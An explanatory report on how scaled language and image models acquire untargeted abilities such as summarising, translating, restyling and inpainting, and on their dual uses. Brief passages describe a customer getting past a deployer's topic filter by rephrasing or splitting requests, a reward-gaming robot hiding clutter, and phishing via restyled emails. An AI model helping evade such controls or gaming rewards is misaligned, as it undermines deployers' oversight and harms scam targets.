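# Unintended Capabilities of Scaled Language and Image Models, and Their Dual Uses

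## Training goals, learned abilities and what "unintended" means

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train on one task, predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. The best-known image generators start with a similarly narrow task, drawing a picture that matches a caption. Both kinds of model can do much more. Between them, they can summarise, translate, imitate a style, fill in the missing part of a photograph and write software, and some of these skills are as useful to fraudsters as to other people.

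A model's abilities can go well beyond the task it was trained on. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model, GPT-2, only to predict the text of about eight million web pages, but the model could also answer questions about a passage. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave it a passage, a series of questions and answers about the passage, one further question and a cue for an answer, and let it continue the text. On CoQA, a reading test of this form, its continuations scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-2's training data included none of those pairs, since CoQA appeared after the team had stopped gathering pages. However, its score was well below that of the best purpose-built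 system, which came close to the human score of 89, and it often answered "who" questions with just any name from the passage.

*Transfer* means doing a task well after training on a different one. It is *zero-shot* when the model gets only an instruction or a cue, with no worked examples and no further training. If examples in the prompt improve the model's performance, that is *in-context learning*, or few-shot learning, and the model's parameters do not change. Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" a little more loosely, applying it to translation prompts that contained pairs of English and French sentences, which later usage would count as few-shot.

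### What the training optimises

Before training a language model, developers cut the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257), and the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. Averaged over a text of n tokens, it gives the *loss*:

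loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a token the model gave a 90% chance, 0.7 for one it gave 50%, and 4.6 for one it gave 1%. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log probabilities to maximise. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so developers can train on a large part of the public web without labelling it. To generate text, software picks a token using the model's prediction, appends it to the text, then repeats the process. The formula has no terms for particular abilities such as summarising,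 answering questions or using French.

Caption-to-image training can work in nearly the same way. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), an early model of this kind with 12 billion parameters, handled pictures as if they were text. A separate network compressed each training picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, which made 1,024 image tokens, and the caption added up to 256 text tokens. The model learned to predict the combined sequence one token at a time, so it could generate a picture when given only a caption. Many later generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from a picture step by step, with the caption as a guide. Their loss measures how well they remove the noise, and it also doesn't measure how well they edit or analyse photographs.

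All of this is *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage. It produces what van Duijn and colleagues call a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use. *Post-training* then shapes how the model follows instructions and behaves. Developers train the model further on examples of the behavior they want, and they often add reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this sequence in unusual detail. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. In a middle stage, it continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. For post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist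 copies of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged their weights into one model.

The K2 Team's pretraining corpus held roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including texts written to demonstrate reasoning, planning and instruction following. The team chose the mixture it predicted would do best on benchmarks, and it added recordings of AI agents at work well before post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. So when a 2026 model plans a long search competently, its developers may well have deliberately included planning in its training. Older models such as GPT-2 therefore give clearer evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone.

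*Scale* covers three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pretraining data. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2, although only 49 billion of them are used to process any one token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for this model.

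Developers tend to raise all three quantities together, which makes it hard to know which one caused an improvement. In *Position*, a critique of loosely worded claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) make this complaint about many of the best-known systems. Radford and colleagues, however, held the dataset fixed while they varied the model. Perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles fell from 37.5 for their smallest version, with 117 million parameters, to 17.5 for GPT-2 itself. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.) The bigger network, which also needed more computation, predicted text better after training on the same data.

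### Three senses of "unintended"

People call an ability unintended when the developers did not train for it, did not expect it, or would rather the model lacked it. Developers sometimes expect an ability they did not train for, or welcome one they did not expect, but writers often conflate the three meanings.

GPT-2 was not trained specifically to summarise, but its developers hoped it would learn to and tested whether it had. They had guessed that a large enough model would learn tasks that web pages happen to demonstrate. They were surprised, however, by how well it translated French, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. Both abilities came from the same training run and neither was a target, so they differ only in what the researchers expected. OpenAI also "did not anticipate" that DALL·E would turn one image into another on request, and had done nothing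 to encourage this ability, but was pleased to have it.

Training can also have a deliberate goal and still produce a surprising result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, including one about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers trained it to win at Go. In the second game of the match, it played a type of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

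Unwanted abilities are not always surprising. DeepSeek deliberately trains a specialist model for coding, and any developer that does so knows that a system able to write working code can also help write malware, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Such a developer wants the skill but objects to one of its uses. Sometimes developers foresee an ability and object to the ability itself. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that models sometimes gain and keep harmful capabilities even when developers explicitly train them not to.

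Unwanted *behaviour* is a separate problem from unintended abilities. Dharna and colleagues write that machine-learning methods often deliver what people asked for but not what they wanted. They imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible, so it stuffs things under the table. The designer intended the robot to be able to pick things up and move them. The fault lies in the reward, and a better one might correct the behaviour without removing any skill.

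"Not targeted" is the least clear of the three, because a task can be missing from the training objective but plentiful in the training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, warns that calling a task "new" can hide a close resemblance to pretraining material. Rogers and Luccioni go much further. They distinguish properties for which the model saw no relevant data from properties the developers were merely unaware of, and they hold that nobody has shown a case of the first kind. They argue that ChatGPT's plausible (and often illegal) chess moves are what one should expect from a model whose data probably included many chess games. GPT-2's French fits their argument, because Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over their supposedly English data and found about 10 megabytes of French.

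The objection counts against any claim that models develop skills with no basis in their training data, but it is hard to settle even when that data is public. The K2 Team has published its 21.6 terabytes of training data, so anyone can search it, but someone must still decide which passages count as practice for a given skill, and Rogers and Luccioni note that no accepted method exists for that. The objection does not affect the weaker claim that an ability is *untargeted*, meaning that nobody chose data, a loss or a reward in order to produce it, whether or not the raw material was in the corpus. The weaker claim is the one that matters for forecasting and control, because a developer who did not know what a model would learn from the corpus is in much the same position as one whose model developed the skill without any relevant data.

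### Two senses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" has also been used in two senses. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews how researchers apply it to language models. Some use it for any capacity that a model was not explicitly trained to have, and give analogical or legal reasoning as examples. Others use it for an ability that appears as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) gives the standard definition of this second sense, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

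An ability can be emergent in one of these senses without being emergent in the other. Radford and colleagues reported that performance on their untargeted tasks climbed fairly steadily as they enlarged the model. Those abilities were emergent in the sense that developers did not target them, but not obviously in the sense that only larger models had them. Conversely, if a developer trained a whole family of models on long division and only the largest learned it, long division would be emergent by scale but entirely deliberate. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) states that the scale definition applies whether or not the models trained on the ability. It also points out that if people built only very large models, nobody could call any ability emergent in this sense, because there would be no smaller models that lacked it.

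Some of the confusion comes from sentences that combine several meanings. Rogers and Luccioni quote a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, which described in-context learning in GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". That phrase means the ability was both untargeted and unforeseen, but it doesn't mention model size. Krakauer and colleagues would prefer a stricter term, for cases where good performance comes with new and simpler internal representations that account for it, and they doubt that many of the published examples qualify.

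From here on, "emergent ability" means only an ability that appears in larger models but not in smaller ones, and "untargeted" describes an ability that training did not aim to produce. Whether emergent abilities truly appear abruptly, or only seem to under certain scoring methods, is a separate dispute.

### Dual use and intended-use control

A capability is *dual-use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an office worker might ask a chatbot to make a stiff email sound warm and official, and a scammer might ask it to do the same for an email meant to steal a password. Both requests call for the same skill and are nearly identical, and the text may not reveal the user's purpose.

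A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks, whatever product a company builds around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system, which adds an interface, filters, web access and other parts. In its example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Companies usually deploy a system for a particular purpose. An *intended-use control* is any technical, contractual or legal measure meant to keep a model to the uses its maker approves. For instance, a shop that builds a customer-service assistant on another firm's model might add a filter that rejects any question unrelated to orders and returns. The filter is part of the shop's system, so the model behind it can still write poems, computer code and warm official emails. A customer may get one of these by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

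## How next-word prediction teaches summarising, translating and restyling

In pretraining, a language model can learn about summarising or translating only from the text it predicts. In 2019 Radford and colleagues argued that web text might be enough. A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), such as the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A system with many uses has to estimate p(output | input, task), because one person may want an article in French and another may want a short version of it.

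A single string of ordinary language can contain a task, its input and its output. A translation exercise can be written as "translate to French", then the English text, then the French text. A reading test can be written as "answer the question", then a document, a question and an answer. Supervised training, in which developers supply the right answers, would measure the model's loss only on the answer tokens, while next-token prediction measures it on every token, including those in the answer. So a model with the lowest possible loss on all such strings also has the lowest possible loss on the answers, and nobody needs to mark where an answer begins.

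That result holds for a perfectly trained model, but real training stops well short of perfection. In preliminary experiments with tidy strings of this kind, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn several tasks at once, but much more slowly than under direct supervision. Web pages are also far less tidy, since their writers often perform a task in passing but rarely name it. On one page in GPT-2's training data, someone who hates the word "perfume" says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. On another, a Canadian politician's remark appears in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English. A model that can translate will predict that English better than one that can't, so each such passage trains the model slightly towards translating.

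The team wanted as many demonstrations as possible, so they gathered pages on a wide range of subjects by following links that Reddit users had upvoted.

### The "TL;DR:" test

Internet users often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary of a long post. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had GPT-2 continue for 100 tokens, and used the first three sentences it generated as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences each shares with a reference summary.

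| Method | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best purpose-built summariser of the time | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| Older neural network trained to summarise | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and slightly lower on the part of the score that counts matching pairs of words. Copying the opening of the article would have scored ten points more than GPT-2 overall. GPT-2's output looked like summaries, but it tended to focus on the end of the article and confuse details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

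The bottom row of the table is better evidence for the argument. The article and the model's parameters were the same in both GPT-2 conditions, but deleting "TL;DR:" from the prompt lowered the score by 6.4 points. GPT-2 had evidently learned from its training data that summaries follow "TL;DR:", so adding it led the model to attempt a summary, though it summarised badly.

### How a cue selects a task

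Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how a cue such as "TL;DR:" changes the probability of what follows. Suppose a model has read to the end of a news article and three things might come next: more of the article, a reader's comment, or a summary. Each has a *prior*, its probability before the cue appears, and a *likelihood*, the probability of seeing "TL;DR:" if that kind of text is coming. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of the three products, gives each option's probability after the cue. The figures here are made up for illustration.

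| What comes next | Prior | Likelihood of "TL;DR:" | Product | Probability after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the article | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1.7% |
| A comment | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 1.7% |
| A summary | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 96.5% |

The cue raises the probability of a summary from 1% to about 97%, because people write "TL;DR:" before summaries and almost nowhere else. The prediction for the next token is then an average over the three cases, weighted by these probabilities:

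p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | task, text) × p(task | text)

Nearly all the probability is on the summary, so the model writes one. A vaguer cue such as "In short," would raise the probability of a summary less. If its likelihoods were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, that probability would reach only about 22%, and the model would usually write something else. This is one reason small changes in wording can affect a model so much when it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

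In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a theory of how examples in a prompt work. They assume that a hidden *concept* shapes the whole of each training document. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the early sentences and use it to predict the later ones. The same kind of inference helps when a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Both examples fit the biography concept, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

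Evidence from several examples multiplies. Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and each example is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives (these numbers are also invented). Three examples bring it to even odds, and five bring it to 99%. But prompts don't read like ordinary documents. After "German", a real biography would continue with an occupation, while the prompt jumps to Gandhi, so the transitions between examples count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still reach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions take away. Longer examples also help, because the inputs are evidence about the concept.

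The proof makes the strong assumptions that the model matches its training distribution exactly, that the documents come from a simple kind of random process (a hidden Markov model), and that the training data already contained the concept behind the prompt. The team also trained small networks on artificial text with this structure. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. Larger networks made better use of the examples even when their pretraining loss was no lower, a result that went beyond the theory.

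Real web text is harder to experiment on. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same document that follow a similar pattern. The researchers replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, trained existing models further on the damaged text, and compared them with models trained further on clean text. They concluded that such repeated patterns are a source of in-context learning. The Bayesian account is still used in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which applies it both to prompts and to a technique that changes a model's internal signals directly. The paper treats each as a way of shifting the model between concepts it learned in pretraining.

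### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the same objective as GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token window, usually 10 to 100. On CoQA, the reading test on which GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. It still did no better than chance on some tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

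Its translation scores show that the first example and later ones can have quite different effects. The scores use BLEU, which compares word sequences with a reference translation.

| Direction | Instruction only | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

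When GPT-3 translated Romanian into English, one example raised its score by almost 19 points, and the next 63 added less than one. A single pair of sentences is too little to learn Romanian from, so GPT-3 must have learned much of the language already. The example showed what kind of text should come next. Examples could not make up for what the model lacked, however, and its translations into Romanian stayed poor. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the tokeniser was designed for almost entirely English text.

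On some word puzzles, by contrast, GPT-3 did much better when the prompt included examples. When it had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters, it solved 8% of the puzzles from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. When the letters had been rotated, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", the corresponding figures were 4%, 22% and 38%. It almost never managed to read a word backwards. The researchers thought GPT-3 was learning to solve these puzzles from the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples and they were unlikely to be in its training data, but they could not confirm this.

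With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, though a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. Some of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, a mistake that a model that had memorised a table of sums would be unlikely to make. GPT-3 could also use invented words after reading a definition. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote a sentence about two people who "screeghed" at each other.

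### Recognising a task and learning a new rule

Examples may improve a model's performance by helping it recognise a task it learned in pretraining, or by letting it work out a rule it has never met. Brown and colleagues could not tell which was happening and suspected that it varied by task, since translation must be learned in pretraining while the word puzzles looked new. A low score without examples does not show that a task is new to the model, because the model may have the skill but fail to connect it with the instruction.

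Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by changing the answers in the prompt. They used 16 classification datasets, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, and models from three families with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. In the normal condition the examples had correct labels. In the *random* condition the researchers picked each example's label at random from the same natural labels, so "The movie is great" might be labelled "negative". These examples show that the task is judging sentiment but not which reviews are positive, so any success must come from recognising the task.

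In the *abstract* condition, the researchers removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary characters, such as 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. Models already associate "0" with negative, so the researchers drew a new assignment for every prompt. A model could succeed only by learning from the examples which character stood for which kind of review.

Accuracy with random labels was similar at every model size and did not rise with more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. Small models could do little with these labels, but the largest GPT-3 model, given 16 examples, did as well as it did with the correct natural labels. So small models recognise a task about as well as large ones, but larger models can also learn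 a new rule from the examples. The gain with abstract labels was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

This second ability may not count as learning, because pretraining text is full of codes, keys and lists in which an arbitrary symbol stands for a category, so working out what symbols mean might be a familiar task. Pan and colleagues concede that what they observed could be an advanced form of recognition. They also tested only classification, in which the model chooses from a few labels. But their experiment does show that a model can follow an assignment of symbols to categories that nobody could have put in its training data, because the researchers drew it at random. Other researchers have looked for the mechanism in attention circuits that copy earlier patterns.

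*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities also compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more strongly were worse at in-context learning. The researchers then combined two small models in a way that used both abilities, and the pair outperformed a model with more than twice their parameters.

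### Where translation comes from

Translation is the best case for tracing an untargeted ability to its source, because software can search training data for sentences that appear in two languages. GPT-2 translated poorly. Radford and colleagues reported 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word dictionary substitution, and 11.5 from French into English. Its training data contained 10 megabytes of French, about one five-hundredth of what earlier unsupervised translation systems had used.

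Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Google had not deliberately included translation examples. Using software that labels the language of each token, they found that 1.4% of the documents and fragments in the data mixed English with another language. They matched sentences by meaning and counted more than 30 million translated pairs, with thousands for each of the 44 languages they studied. In a sample of 100 passages that mixed English and French, 20 contained translations and another 20 looser equivalents, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the rest contained foreign titles and names, people switching language mid-conversation, or unrelated text from the same web page.

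The accidental translations were good enough to train an ordinary translation system. Trained on 3.3 million of the French and English pairs, the system scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 when trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

Briakou and colleagues tested how much PaLM's ability to translate depended on translations in its training data. They trained smaller versions of the model with and without the text that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. When the prompt contained no examples, removing this text cut the 1-billion-parameter model's average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2, so the larger model could apparently learn more from weaker hints. It still scored 17.3 when the team removed all the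 foreign-language text they could identify, although their filters missed some and the model managed this only for languages in the Latin alphabet.

These results support Rogers and Luccioni's suspicion that abilities that seem spontaneous have a source in the training data. PaLM's data contained such a source for all 44 languages, and nobody had known how large it was.

The same data also contained labels that introduce translations. Researchers usually ask for a translation by writing the names of the languages in English, as in "French:", and this was one of the most common labels before translations in PaLM's data. Web pages also use the language's own name for itself, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to these native names for translations out of English, the full model wrote in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%, and the translations improved by 14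 points on a 100-point measure of matching character sequences. This suggests that much of what had looked like poor translation was a failure to recognise which language the user wanted. With five examples in the prompt, the two labels worked equally well.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, from January 2026, shows more clearly which text matters. Removing all bilingual documents from a training corpus lowered the average translation score from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8. Putting back only documents with parallel translations, between 10% and 17% of the bilingual material, raised it to 20.2. Putting back text in which writers switch between languages instead, 72% of the material, raised it only to 12.4. Without bilingual text, the model answered in German only 44% of the time when it should have, down from 87%, and the German it did write was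 worse. Parallel text therefore seems to teach both what the task is and how to do it.

In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), researchers trained a model on parallel text first and ordinary text afterwards, and it completely lost its ability to translate between English and Chinese once the parallel text ran out. The same study found that models with no deliberately added parallel data more often translated a word correctly if it had happened to appear near its translation in the training text.

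GPT-2 and PaLM learned to translate without their developers targeting that ability, but developers of many recent models deliberately add translations to the training data. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) describes continued training on bilingual text in more than 500 languages, and *HPLT 3.0* (2025) released about 230 million parallel documents covering 406 language pairs.

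### Restyling text by prompt

Text style transfer means rewriting a passage in a different style while keeping its meaning. Earlier systems needed labelled examples of each style, which limited them to a few common ones such as polite or formal. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to accept any style a user could describe. They mainly used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

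The model often failed when simply asked to rewrite a sentence. Asked for a more positive version of "that is an ugly dress", it might reply that the user sounded like a great writer. In a test on 50 sentences and six unusual styles, such as "more melodramatic" or "include a metaphor", it gave no valid answer 25.4% of the time. When the request came after several examples of rewritten sentences, each with a different instruction and none in the requested style, invalid answers fell to 0.6%. In Bayesian terms, the examples were evidence that the text was a series of rewrites, so the instruction only had to specify the next one. The same examples could therefore be used for any style.

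Professional raters scored the results almost as highly for style, meaning and fluency as versions the researchers had written. On a standard test of turning negative reviews positive and vice versa, the conversational version of LaMDA succeeded 59% of the time with a plain request, 91% with the mixed examples and 94% with five examples of the exact task, as scored by a classifier. Larger versions of GPT-3 did much better than smaller ones. When 30 members of a creative writing group tried the method in a story editor, they made 333 requests, including "to be less diabolical" and "to be about mining".

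Keeping the content was harder. One test sentence described an old man in a weatherbeaten brown coat standing in the middle of a street. The melodramatic version included "the light of life faded from his sunken eyes" but dropped the coat. The more descriptive version added snow, a telephone booth and late afternoon sun. The originals averaged 66 characters and the model's rewrites averaged 107, and raters were told not to mark down changes of meaning that the style required. A novelist may welcome the extra details, but they would be errors in a news summary. Reif and colleagues also pointed out that a user could just as easily ask for a text to be "more racist".

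### Size, instruction tuning and good summaries

By 2022, large models wrote far better summaries than GPT-2 had, and it was tempting to give scale the credit. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested that explanation. They compared plain GPT-3 models with versions that had gone through *instruction tuning*, a form of post-training in which developers train a model on many tasks phrased as requests. Paid annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to the article, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are the results for the CNN and Daily Mail articles:

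| Model and prompt | Share faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 350 million parameters, instruction only | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Plain, 175 billion, instruction only | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Plain, 175 billion, five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million, instruction only | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion, instruction only | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
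| The dataset's own reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |

The small instruction-tuned model beat a plain model 500 times its size. The plain model often ignored the request. After summarising an article about a £140,000 handbag, it wrote "What is the main idea of the article?", a question that might come next if the request were part of a school worksheet.

Five examples closed most of the gap without changing any of the large model's parameters, so the model could already summarise well but had lacked a clear enough cue. Instruction tuning appears to make an ordinary request work as that cue. It may also have taught the small model something about summarising. Zhang and colleagues did not know exactly how the tuned models had been trained, and thought that summaries in the tuning data might explain part of the models' success. They also had to infer the sizes of those models from OpenAI's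 product names. Size did matter among the plain models, as the first two rows show. The evidence suggests that scale alone does not explain how well a model summarises, though it may still affect how much ability there is for examples or tuning to bring out.

Examples can also teach a model to write unfaithful summaries. The creators of a second dataset used the opening sentence of each BBC article as its reference summary, and annotators found only 37% of these faithful to the rest of the article. With five of them as examples, the best instruction-tuned model's share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%. The poor references also cast doubt on older scores. GPT-2's ROUGE results measured how closely its summaries resembled website highlights, which annotators later rated below the output of most of the models in this study.

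For a fairer comparison with people, the researchers paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles. Annotators liked the writers' summaries and the best model's about equally, though the annotators agreed very little with one another. The model's style differed from the writers' in that it copied longer passages from the article, averaging about 12 words rather than about two.

Instruction tuning has not always improved the summaries of later models. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models and found that the best, including a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, matched models with 70 billion while writing shorter summaries. Most models performed about the same before and after instruction tuning, and the untuned versions were often more consistent with the article's facts. Only the Llama 3.2 models clearly improved, writing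 more general summaries after tuning instead of including too many details. Simple prompts also worked better than elaborate ones.

The study does not establish why. Newer base models may need less help to recognise a request because their pretraining data already contains so many. The K2 Team's corpus, for example, includes texts written to demonstrate instruction following. If this explanation is right, it has become harder to tell, for summarising as for translation, whether pretraining produced the ability by accident or developers put it there.

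## How generators fill in missing parts of text, pictures and speech

A summary or a translation comes after the text it is based on, so a language model can produce one simply by continuing to write. Filling a gap is harder, because some of the known material lies beyond the gap. In principle, though, any model that assigns a probability to every complete text or picture x already determines what belongs in a gap:

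p(missing | known) = p(missing, known) / p(known)

The probability of a particular way of filling a gap is the probability of the completed whole, divided by the sum of that probability over every possible way of filling the gap. A model of whole texts or pictures therefore implies an answer for any gap, even if it wasn't trained to fill gaps. But computing the answer can take an impractical amount of computation, and the model's design determines which gaps are easy to fill.

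Suppose a left-to-right language model has to fill the gap in "The ___ barked", using these invented probabilities. After "The", it gives "man" a probability of 5% and "dog" 2%. It gives "barked" a probability of 0.05% after "The man" and 5% after "The dog". Multiplying along each sentence gives 0.000025 for "man" and 0.001 for "dog", so if these were the only candidates, "dog" would have a probability of about 98%. A model that simply continued from "The" would write "man" more often. An exact calculation with GPT-2's vocabulary would require trying 50,257 tokens for a one-token gap and about 10⁴⁷ combinations for a ten-token gap. Only a gap at the end of the text takes little computation, because the model's ordinary predictions already take all the known text into account.

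DALL·E had the same limitation in two dimensions. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 250 million captioned pictures to model the joint distribution of captions and images. The model drew its 32 by 32 grid of image tokens row by row, starting at the top left. OpenAI reported that it could redraw any rectangle of an existing picture, provided the rectangle reached the bottom-right corner. No surviving part of the picture then lies directly below or to the right of a new token, so the model can work from what is above and to the left.

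If the hole covers the central 16 by 16 tokens of the picture, 768 tokens of the original survive, but the model has read only 264 of them when it draws its first new one. It also finishes the hole before it reaches the bottom quarter of the picture, so it might draw a dog's body with no information about where the original photograph has the paws.

### Moving the gap to the end of the text

Programmers often want a model to write the missing part of a function, or a description above code that already exists. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, made this possible for left-to-right models by rearranging the training text. Their software cut a document at two random points, moved the middle piece to the end, and put a marker token in front of each piece:

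(prefix, middle, suffix) → (prefix, suffix, middle)

The model was still trained to predict the next token, but it now read the text on both sides of the gap before predicting the middle. To fill a gap in a user's text, software gives the model the prefix, the suffix and the marker for the middle. The model then writes until it produces an end-of-text token, which in training marked where the middle met the suffix.

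The team tested whether rearranging training documents made models worse, using eight model sizes from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with and without rearrangement, on 100 billion tokens of either ordinary language or code. Models trained with half their documents rearranged did as well as the others at predicting ordinary text and on standard benchmarks. In further runs, the team found no drop in performance with up to 90% of documents rearranged, but a clear drop at 100%. Their explanation for the lack of harm is that a rearranged document amounts to three shorter documents, each of which the model still reads from left to right.

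Adding the skill afterwards took much more training. The researchers tried 16 ways of fine-tuning a model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens in the ordinary order. Only one matched a model whose training had included rearranged text from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens, with 90% of the documents rearranged. The researchers suspected that ordinary pretraining had made it harder to change which parts of a document the model draws on.

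The skill also depended on the kind of gaps used in training. A model trained only on gaps that began and ended at line breaks filled 58.6% of single-line gaps in a test with computer programs, but just 1.5% of gaps that began and ended at random characters. A model trained on random-character gaps filled 55.7% of the single-line gaps and 32.1% of the random-character ones. The loss was a poor guide to such differences. Rearranging a larger share of the documents barely changed the loss on gaps, but it steadily raised the share of completed programs that worked.

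Filling a gap takes more planning than continuing a text. In one of the team's examples, a passage starts with a childhood love of video games and has to end with an interest in AI research. In one attempt, the model wrote about playing for 13 hours a day and skipping classes, and ran out of space before it got close to the subject of research. *Meet in the Middle* (2023) instead adds a second model that reads from right to left, and the two models write from opposite sides of the gap until their texts join. With either method, developers have to train for text infilling deliberately, whereas GPT-2 learned to translate without its developers targeting that skill.

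### Inpainting with a model trained only to remove noise

A diffusion model has no first or last pixel. In training, software mixes each picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and the picture fades into noise. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To generate a picture, software starts with pure noise and uses these predictions to remove it gradually. The network processes the whole picture at every step, so known pixels on all sides of a missing area can affect what appears there.

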